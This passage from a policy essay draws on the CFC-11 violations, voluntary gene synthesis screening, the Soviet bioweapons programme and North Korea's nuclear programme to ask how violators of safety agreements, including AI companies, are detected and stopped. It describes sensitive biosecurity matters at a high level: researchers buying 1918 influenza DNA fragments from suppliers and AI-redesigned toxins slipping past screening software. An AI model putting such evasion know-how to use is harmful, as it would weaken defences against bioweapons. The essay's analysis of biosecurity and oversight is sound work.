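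However, the decline could slow without any cheating. Most CFC-11 is destroyed in the stratosphere, so if less of it gets there, more stays in the air. Montzka and colleagues had several reasons to think this did not fully explain the slowdown. Most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between the two hemispheres had grown by 50%. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, and CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

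Detailed models of the atmosphere using the weather of those years could not reproduce the measurements with constant emissions, although changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely source, because the fraction escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. That left unreported new production as the best explanation.

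Monitoring the ozone layer itself would have been a much worse way to detect the violation. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later the hole was the largest in a decade, which ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex, a ring of winds around Antarctica. The amount of long-lived chlorine in the air cannot change that much in a year. Anyone monitoring only the ozone hole would have had to distinguish the effect of a small violation from very large swings caused by the weather.

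### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show which country a plume came from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. These stations record a jump in concentration whenever the wind brings polluted air. As the researchers explained in Dialogue Earth, they then used weather data to simulate how plumes travel and infer where the extra gas came from.

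CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China were 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

Nobody has firmly located the rest. Satellite readings suggest sources in the Arabian Peninsula, northern India and Nepal, but much of the world has no station near enough to trace a plume. An article in The Conversation (2019) noted this gap and called for more stations so that scientists could identify future violations faster.

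Air samples also could not show which industry was responsible, but investigators on the ground helped identify it. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 after the ban.

### The return to decline

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams from 2018 to 2019, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*. The 2019 total of 52 ± 10 gigagrams was close to the 2008–2012 annual average of 56. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres shrank again, and at Mauna Loa CFC-11 concentrations no longer rose and fell with those of other industrial gases, which still varied together. These changes came before the COVID-19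 pandemic slowed industry. After correcting for changes in air circulation, the paper still found that emissions had earlier risen by 13 ± 7 gigagrams.

Emissions from eastern China fell from about 15 gigagrams a year in 2014–2017 to 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams in 2019. The region accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global decline, so producers elsewhere probably cut back too.

Exactly what made the illegal producers stop is less clear. China carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019, announced tougher enforcement and closed some illegal plants. But the inspectors found little production compared with the rise in emissions that scientists had measured. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had also started to fall one or two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. This suggests that production dropped during 2017 and 2018, perhaps partly before the first paper came out in May 2018.

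Montzka and colleagues think enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, probably caused the decline. The finds may have been small because many producers expected inspectors to come and quit. If so, the threat of discovery did more to reduce emissions than the inspections themselves, though nobody has direct evidence of the producers' motives.

Some of them may not have stopped. Emissions in 2019 were still 2 to 24 gigagrams above what the old bank alone should have produced. Foam made during the illegal years also leaks, which would explain some of that excess, but the upper end of the range could also include emissions from continuing production.

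### Seven years to respond, decades before the harm

| Date | Event | Time since emissions began to rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Emissions begin to rise | – |
| 2016 | NOAA scientists discuss the uneven decline at conferences, unsure of the cause | About 3 years |
| May 2018 | Montzka and colleagues publish evidence of new production | About 5 years |
| Late 2018 | China starts inspections | Almost 6 years |
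| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues trace much of the rise to eastern China | Over 6 years |
| End of 2019 | Emissions are back to about their earlier level | Almost 7 years |
| February 2021 | Scientists publish evidence of the decline | About 8 years |

Detection took most of the time. A change of less than half a percentage point in a yearly rate could be caused by weather, and ruling that out takes several years of data. Peer review of the first paper added six months. Attribution and response then went faster than one would expect from the timing condition, because they overlapped. China began inspections before anyone had published the regional measurements.

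The harm was much slower. While the illegal emissions lasted, total chlorine in the lower atmosphere kept falling, but about 22% more slowly than before. Rigby told Inside Climate News, in *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*, that the emissions were not enough to undo the ozone layer's recovery, but could delay it if they persisted. In 2022, scientists expected ozone to return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

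The likely effect of leaving the emissions unchecked is disputed. EFCTC, a European industry body for fluorocarbons, said in 2018 that the extra emissions added about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere, and that their effect on ozone recovery would be insignificant even if they continued. Later estimates suggest a larger effect. If production had kept total emissions at their 2002–2016 average, the air would have held about 300 parts per trillion of additional chlorine in 2100. Montzka and colleagues expect the illegal production up to 2019 to add less than 60 parts per trillion, or under 2.5% of the chlorine from other gases, provided the decline in emissions lasts.

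On either view, there were decades to act, so seven years was fast enough. If serious harm had come within two years, the same scientists could only have explained it afterwards.

The response did not remove the 90 to 725 gigagrams of CFC-11 that illegal production had added to the bank, mostly in foam. That addition would raise future emissions from the bank by 6% to 45%, and inspectors can do little about foam already inside walls.

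### Why closing the factories was possible

Foam makers had other chemicals they could use, so the industry could continue without the illegal supply. The producers seem to have been private businesses in countries that had joined the treaty. China had the inspectors and the legal authority to close the ones operating there, and once the emissions became public, it had much more to lose by protecting them than by shutting them down.

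A defecting AI company could be in a stronger position than the CFC-11 producers were. Its customers might be able to switch to a careful company's model, much as foam makers could switch chemicals, but its government may see the company as a strategic asset and want it to continue. We can learn little about that situation from the CFC-11 case, because no government openly defended the producers.

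Violations would also be harder to detect with AI. Even if CFC-11 producers hid their factories, the gas would still reach Mauna Loa, where it could be measured. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable, so monitors have to look for chips and data centres.

### The treaty behind the response

The CFC-11 producers were breaking a binding ban. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which is rare for a treaty. China had already accepted the controls and had laws to enforce, so it did not have to be persuaded that the controls were a good idea.

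Trade rules helped bring countries into the treaty. The Protocol forbids members to trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. This penalty is more credible than the threat to stop contributing, which Barrett found weak in large groups, because as more countries join, an outsider loses more of its trade and each member gives up very little by refusing to deal with the few still outside.

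The treaty also made compliance cheaper. It gave developing countries later deadlines, and a Multilateral Fund, financed mainly by richer members, helps them meet their obligations. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes how UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the fund's projects. The money can pay to replace equipment or convert a factory, so a poorer country can comply without losing an industry. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, announced that members had agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years.

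Careful AI companies that rely on voluntary controls have no such backing. They can show that a rival has skipped its safety tests, but they cannot send inspectors to its offices or cut off its foreign trade. The CFC-11 case is therefore good evidence that a majority with a strong treaty can stop a minority of private violators, but much weaker evidence that a majority with only pledges can.

### Gaps in the monitoring

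After the CFC-11 episode, the treaty's members set out to add stations in regions where nobody could trace emissions. Progress has been slow, and some existing measurements are now at risk. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they adopted no decision on regional monitoring. They also failed to agree on better licensing systems and measures against illegal trade, even as voluntary tools. A producer who started up today in a region without stations might therefore be as hard to locate as the source of the untraced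 part of the CFC-11 rise.

There is another unexplained mismatch between atmospheric measurements and countries' own data, this time in emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls. Members asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily.

Some of the remaining damage involves no defection. The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 3.6% and finds that this use of the chemicals grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar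 regions by about seven years, with a range of 6 to 11. China's inspectors could shut an illegal CFC-11 plant under existing law, but to reduce these emissions the treaty's members would have to change its rules or persuade companies to do more than the rules require.

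## Gene synthesis screening: voluntary controls with suppliers outside them

China could close illegal CFC-11 plants because a treaty and its own laws banned the chemical. Companies that make DNA to order have mostly relied on promises to one another, so their position is closer to that of careful AI companies. Customers send a genetic sequence as text, and the companies make the DNA and ship it. Researchers use this service, called gene synthesis, to develop vaccines, diagnostics and gene therapies.

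The same service could supply the parts of a dangerous virus. A virus is little more than genetic code in a protein shell, and the code of many viruses is freely available online. In 2002, microbiologists built the poliovirus genome from scratch for $300,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. The same material would now cost less than $1,000.

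In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his own DNA company and others screen orders before filling them. The supplier compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use, and then decides whether to make the DNA. Screening is mainly a defence against individuals and small groups, because a government with its own weapons laboratories, as the Soviet Union had, would not need to place an order.

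### The consortium and its 80%

In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. It had grown to 23 members by the time the Engineering Biology Research Consortium published *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* in 2022.

Members promise to follow a common protocol. They screen the complete sequence of every gene order against a shared database of regulated pathogens, according to the founding announcement, Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. They also screen their customers. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen, but EBRC notes that the consortium does not require another test afterwards.

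The often-cited figure that the consortium covers 80% of the market dates to 2009, when its five founders said they represented about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to ATUM's copy of the announcement. The trade magazine GEN reported instead that they produced 80% of all synthesised genes, which is a measure of output rather than capacity. The estimate is the companies' own, and EBRC described the true share of DNA synthesis that companies screen as unknown. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that the consortium has "the majority" of capacity.

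Even an accurate share of capacity would be a poor guide to how many suppliers screen. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. If the consortium still had 23 members, they would be about 12% of those companies. Some non-members screen too, but outsiders can rarely tell which. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a wider count of more than 700 known DNA providers, of which only a small fraction have screening that the public can identify.

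### Why 80% coverage need not mean 80% protection

Market share is a poor measure of protection because dangerous orders are unlikely to be spread across suppliers in the same way as ordinary ones. An ill-intentioned buyer needs only one supplier that does not screen, and can look for it.

If eight of ten equally sized suppliers screen every order without error and the other two screen none, coverage is 80% by both number of companies and capacity. How much protection this gives depends on the buyer.

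| What the buyer does | Chance of getting the DNA |
|---|---|
| Orders once, from a supplier picked at random | 20% |
| Tries up to three suppliers at random | 53% |
| Keeps trying suppliers at random, with no penalty for a refusal | 100% |
| Keeps trying, but each refusal has a 50% chance of ending the attempt | 36% |
| Finds out beforehand which two do not screen | 100% |

If eight of ten suppliers screen orders, they provide 80% protection only against a buyer who orders once at random and gives up if refused. If the buyer tries three suppliers, the chance that all three screen is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%, so the buyer succeeds 53% of the time. A buyer who can keep ordering after refusals will succeed by the ninth order at the latest, because only eight suppliers will refuse. The eight provide no protection against a buyer who first finds out which suppliers don't screen. If one of the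 other two started screening, coverage would rise to 90%, but this buyer would still succeed.

Similarly, someone who wants an AI model's help with a weapon can get it from a single sufficiently capable model without safeguards, even if every other company refuses.

IFP argues that this weakest-link view is wrong for DNA, because a supplier that refuses an order can also report the buyer to the police, and fear of being reported may stop people from ordering at all. The 36% in the table shows how much this could matter. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did.

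IFP therefore aims both to have more than 80% of suppliers screen and to make it hard for a bad actor to tell which ones don't. In a model that Sentinel Bio built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, raising coverage from 10% to 20% hardly helps, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%.

This is a good argument that partial coverage has some value, but it depends heavily on keeping buyers uncertain. Screening is harder to hide than a transmitter in a car, because a supplier's employees and regular customers know something about its checks. Deterrence also has little effect on a person who expects to die or doesn't care about prison. Nobody can test the model against experience, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon.

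### What happened when researchers tested the screening

The example with ten suppliers optimistically assumed that screening always works. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested this assumption in October 2023. With approval from the FBI, his team ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them (95%) shipped DNA. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the team received enough to make the virus three times over. He adds in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that buying the fragments was surprisingly easy even from companies that check their orders, so the problem was not confined to suppliers outside the voluntary system.

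Someone who obtains the DNA still needs laboratory skill to make a virus from it. In a randomised trial co-funded by Sentinel Bio, 153 novices did laboratory work for eight weeks. AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially help them complete the full set of tasks needed to synthesise a virus, but participants with access to the models did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. If newer models help more, lack of skill will protect people less, and safety will depend more on screening.

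A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. IFP says that people hotly debated its methodology, but that several unpublished studies, developed with extensive involvement from industry and governments, reached the same overall conclusion. EBRC planned one of these exercises for 2024 and 2025, and its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes consulting suppliers and law enforcement on the design. Such involvement makes the finding harder to dismiss as the work of hostile outsiders, but independent researchers cannot check results that remain secret.

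Some companies that screen have criticised the voluntary system. Gammack calls it largely an honour system and says responsible companies across the industry agree that it is insufficient. He wants national standards with real consequences for suppliers that ignore them.

A Microsoft-led study tested the screening software instead of the companies. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software no longer flagged them. The software missed thousands of the redesigned versions, according to Microsoft's page on the resulting Science paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). These were computer designs, and many might not have worked as toxins. In laboratory tests that IFP cites, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function.

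The researchers had noticed the problem in 2023. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), they first told the consortium and biosecurity experts in US federal agencies, then worked on patches, and published only in October 2025. Suppliers had updated their software by then. For the careful companies, this is about as well as containment can go, because they learned of the weakness early and could fix it before any known attack. But a patch has no effect at a supplier that doesn't run the software.

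Screening may become harder to repair. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) acknowledge in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in AI and DNA assembly have already forced Sentinel Bio to change its strategy, and that screening could become less robust than they had hoped.

### What a supplier saves by not screening

Screening is a public good, so a supplier has little private reason to pay for it. Even damage to the supplier's reputation is uncertain, because investigators might never trace misused DNA back to the company that sold it. Companies that skip screening can also undercut the others on price and speed, as Rogue Scholar's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) points out.

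Checking sequences is now cheap, and some of the tools are free. Checking customers costs more because staff may have to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. According to a study cited by IFP, a human check costs $14.04 per customer, compared with $1.18 with help from AI. Since a typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, a human check could cost 7% to 20% of the value of a new customer's first order, while an AI-assisted check would cost less than 2%.

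The savings from skipping screening should therefore shrink but will not disappear. Screening also delays some orders, and a careful supplier sometimes has to turn one down. Gammack expects that when companies must choose between guaranteed revenue and following voluntary guidance, one of them will eventually choose the revenue.

### Making screening a condition of purchase

A research funder can change this calculation without regulating suppliers directly. If it requires scientists to buy DNA with grant money only from companies that screen, companies that don't screen lose those customers.

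Suppose a supplier has annual sales of $10 million, including $4 million to grant-funded laboratories, and spends $300,000 a year on screening. Skipping the checks would save it $300,000 but put $4 million of sales at risk, which is why the penalty can be effective. The penalty is also credible, like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, because the funder loses very little by imposing it. But a supplier with no grant-funded customers would save the $300,000 without putting any sales at risk.

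The United States moved to this approach after years of voluntary guidance from its health department. In April 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal life-science funding that recipients buy from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The condition also affected suppliers abroad. A German supplier that IFP spoke to adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

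The 2024 rule was weak because suppliers only had to declare that they screened, and some that declared this performed poorly in later tests. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, recommended that grant recipients buy only from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued for applying the condition to whole institutions so that it would affect more purchases.

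The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests screening tools and suppliers, so a supplier's own word is no longer enough.
- Certified suppliers verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
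- New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Grant recipients that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

Wang (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, for China Science Daily, that several biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. Drew Endy of Stanford considers verification real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules cover newly sold benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. Esvelt notes that the policy does not cover privately funded researchers, but he hopes suppliers will decide to screen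 all their customers anyway.

The policy may also make it harder to hide from buyers which suppliers screen orders. Laboratories need to find out which suppliers qualify, and IFP had warned that a public list of companies that screen would show attackers which ones to avoid. A law that applied to every supplier in the country would reduce this problem.

A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI reports that major US suppliers support legislation for the whole American market. Careful companies would benefit from such a law because their competitors would have to pay for the same checks. In mid-November 2026, NTI was still urging Congress to combine this bill with one from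 the House and pass it in the next session.

### Suppliers beyond American rules

Britain and the European Union have moved in the same direction, but more slowly. The British government issued screening guidance in October 2024 and, according to IFP, made mandatory screening a priority in 2025. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that a British mandate would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, though such estimates depend on guesses about how often someone would attempt an attack. The EU included screening in its Biotech Act, which otherwise mostly reduces regulation. IFP says that as of June 2026, no government had yet put a mandate on suppliers into practice.

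Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to spread screening abroad without a treaty. The German supplier is some evidence for this, but the incentive is weaker for companies that sell mainly to local customers. By IFP's count, 25% of gene-length suppliers are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the EU. If all three required screening and every company complied, 69% of these suppliers would screen, so reaching IFP's target of more than 80% would also require many companies elsewhere to screen.

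China has more of these suppliers than any other country, and some leading Chinese companies already screen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes adding screening to the US-China AI talks. It argues that neither government has a strong reason to object, since DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost and AI developers very little.

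## Two arms-control failures: the Soviet Union and North Korea

Governments can make germ weapons without ordering any DNA. The main safeguard against this is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret programme. For well over a decade, the other members could not prove that the programme existed. North Korea's violation of the nuclear treaty was much easier to detect. Inspectors had good evidence within months of their first visit, but North Korea still built the bomb.

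### A ban without inspectors

The Convention has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspections would also have been difficult, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. The treaty allows work on pathogens for protective and other peaceful purposes, so an inspector who found anthrax would still have to determine its purpose. Members later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and members have not agreed on one since.

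President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) points out that the Soviet government decided at about the same time to build a large programme around newly discovered biotechnologies. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union built up from the mid-1970s and passed off as civilian. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on germ weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The military had five more sites.

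Soviet leaders may have thought they were only keeping up with the United States. In the late 1960s the US government fed them false hints that it had a secret germ weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, says these hints may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped developing germ weapons. Without inspections, the United States had no easy way to prove that it had stopped.

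### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. American intelligence analysts blamed an accident at a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The Soviet explanation was somewhat plausible, since anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917.

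Some allies and independent American experts doubted the American claim, saying it rested on thin evidence (Los Angeles Times, 1992). In 1988 two Soviet physicians visited the United States and presented a detailed account of 96 cases, 79 from eating bad meat and 17 from infection through the skin. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, attended the meetings with several of his later co-authors. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that they found the account plausible but thought it needed more evidence. The account was false, but its convincing detail still left well-informed outsiders undecided nine years after the deaths.

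Outsiders learned the full size of the programme only from insiders who defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the leading institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, left for the United States in 1992.

History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents that show the Kremlin rebuffed American and British protests even after Pasechnik had begun to talk. In 1992, after the meat story had lasted 13 years, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the epidemic. He had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. Even after his acknowledgment, the head of Russia's disarmament committee said he doubted that the infection had come from the military site.

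### Reconstructing the leak

Meselson, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin and their colleagues began work in the city in June 1992. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families. They also used gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and interviews with relatives. They removed three people from the list because their tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

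They then worked out where the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place, 60 were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19, a military microbiology site, to the southern edge of the city.

A few patients who lived and worked elsewhere helped to establish the date. Five of them had attended army reserve classes that began on 2 April at a base next to Compound 19. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Airport records show that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and it rarely blew that way during the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle had also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

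Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April. Contaminated meat could hardly have infected people along the path of that day's wind. The autopsies also supported an airborne release. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* describes damage to lymph nodes in the chest typical of people who have breathed in the spores.

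The study is very strong evidence about the leak but much weaker evidence about the weapons programme. Officials at the site said they had been developing a vaccine, which the treaty allowed, and the researchers could not establish what work had caused the release. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that a laboratory experiment might involve. Even if American analysts had proved in 1980 that the spores came from Compound 19, they would have known about only one accident at one site and would still have had to discover Biopreparat.

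Illegal CFC-11 kept reaching monitoring stations, but the Soviet programme produced only one conspicuous signal in its first several years, and that came from an accident. The programme was probably well established by then, and Pasechnik did not defect until ten years later. If the Soviet Union had used its weapons in the 1980s, other countries would have been badly unprepared.

Other states did little to bring about the end of the Soviet biological weapons program. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Yeltsin promised to stop the work, but outsiders could not fully confirm that he did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", partly because outsiders do not know what has happened inside three military laboratories. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the inherited capability Russia has dismantled.

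### North Korea's missing plutonium

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is much stronger. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear states promise to negotiate on disarmament.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but inspections began only in May 1992, after it had declared its nuclear material. Inspectors checked the declaration by chemical analysis. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which has to be separated from the spent fuel before it can be used in a bomb. Separation leaves radioactive waste, and plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should match. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002),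 North Korea's did not, which suggested that it had undeclared plutonium.

The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two buildings missing from North Korea's declaration, both of a type that normally holds nuclear waste. North Korea had planted trees and used other camouflage to disguise the buildings, according to a United Nations account. When the agency's director general, Hans Blix, pressed for samples from the sites in late 1992, North Korean officials said that taking them would not be "normal" on such a visit.

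Detection and attribution had therefore taken about half a year. What followed was mostly a series of requests:

- In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's board declared it in breach of its obligations in April and referred the matter to the Security Council, which called on it to comply.
- North Korea had meanwhile given notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, as WISE International recounts.
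- In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made. The IAEA suspended all technical assistance except medical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

Former US President Jimmy Carter flew to North Korea that June, and his visit led to the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. In exchange, the United States would arrange for two modern power reactors and supply fuel oil in the meantime. IAEA inspectors stayed at the main nuclear complex, Yongbyon, to check the freeze.

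The agreement secured a substantial freeze, which covered two unfinished reactors with a combined planned output 50 times that of the one already working. North Korea never completed them. But the agreement let North Korea put off accounting for its undeclared plutonium until just before it received the first key nuclear components for the new reactors, which the suppliers later scheduled for mid-2005. The IAEA said it would need three or four years to check everything, and North Korea refused even to discuss a programme of work.

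In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which can be used instead of plutonium to make a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries. In December North Korea announced it was lifting the freeze, began cutting the monitoring seals and ordered the inspectors to leave. Stopping the oil punished one violation, but it also gave North Korea a reason to end the monitoring that had kept its plutonium programme frozen. People still disagree about whether the United States should have kept the deal going while it negotiated over the uranium.

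North Korea left the NPT in January 2003, arguing that it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993 and so had only one more day to wait. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, about fourteen years after inspectors had found the mismatch. Inspectors returned under a later agreement, but North Korea cut off their access again in 2009.

### The arsenal in 2026

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. Their institute's estimate of assembled warheads has risen by 10 in a year and by 30 since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), so it has doubled while the country was under sanctions.

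Other estimates vary widely. President Trump said 57 in August 2026. The next day, South Korea's defence minister told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, then said he had taken this from a private research institute, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, spoke in April of "a few dozen" and said production was hard to calculate without visiting the site. Satellites can show a new building but not how many centrifuges are running inside it.

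North Korea is also open about its plans. In June 2026 its leader, Kim Jong Un, visited a new enrichment plant and claimed that the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. Davenport (2026) notes in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* that satellite images had shown what is probably the same plant under construction since December 2024. The IAEA had watched the construction but could not stop it.

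### Why knowing was not enough

Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, so North Korea could threaten it with ordinary artillery long before it had a nuclear weapon. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994. The strike would probably have destroyed it, but could have started a war that killed very large numbers of South Koreans.

Such a threat is hard to make credible, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a strike has a one-in-four chance of starting a war that kills 400,000 people, an expected loss of 100,000 lives. Suppose tolerating the programme has a 5% chance of leading to a nuclear attack that kills a million, an expected loss of 50,000. A government that believes these figures will not strike. If North Korea can guess the figures, it has little reason to stop its programme.

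Waiting then makes a strike less attractive. Once North Korea has nuclear weapons, the same war might kill two million people, so the expected deaths from striking rise to 500,000. Even if the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack has quadrupled to 20%, the expected deaths from tolerating the weapons are 200,000, so waiting is still the better choice. Each government can sensibly decide to wait and still leave its successor a worse problem. Different guesses could make striking the better choice, particularly if North Korea seemed likely to sell weapons.

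In such a case, other countries lose their chance to respond once the defector can do too much damage in return, even if no one has used a bomb. North Korea may have been partly able to do that from the start. Iran, by contrast, had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Five months later, the IAEA (2025) said its inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities, though without full access. Other governments may conclude from the two cases that a defector is safest if it finishes its weapons quickly.

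Economic pressure avoids the risk of war, but it depends heavily on China, which accounts for most of North Korea's foreign trade. China has voted for sanctions and does not want a nuclear crisis next door. But it probably fears North Korea's collapse more, since that could send refugees into China and leave a unified Korea allied with the United States on its border. It has therefore been unwilling to apply enough pressure to endanger North Korea's government. On a visit in June 2026, President Xi Jinping praised an "invincible friendship" between the two countries, according to The European Conservative's *Expert Analysis Estimates Size of North Korean Nuclear Arsenal* (2026).

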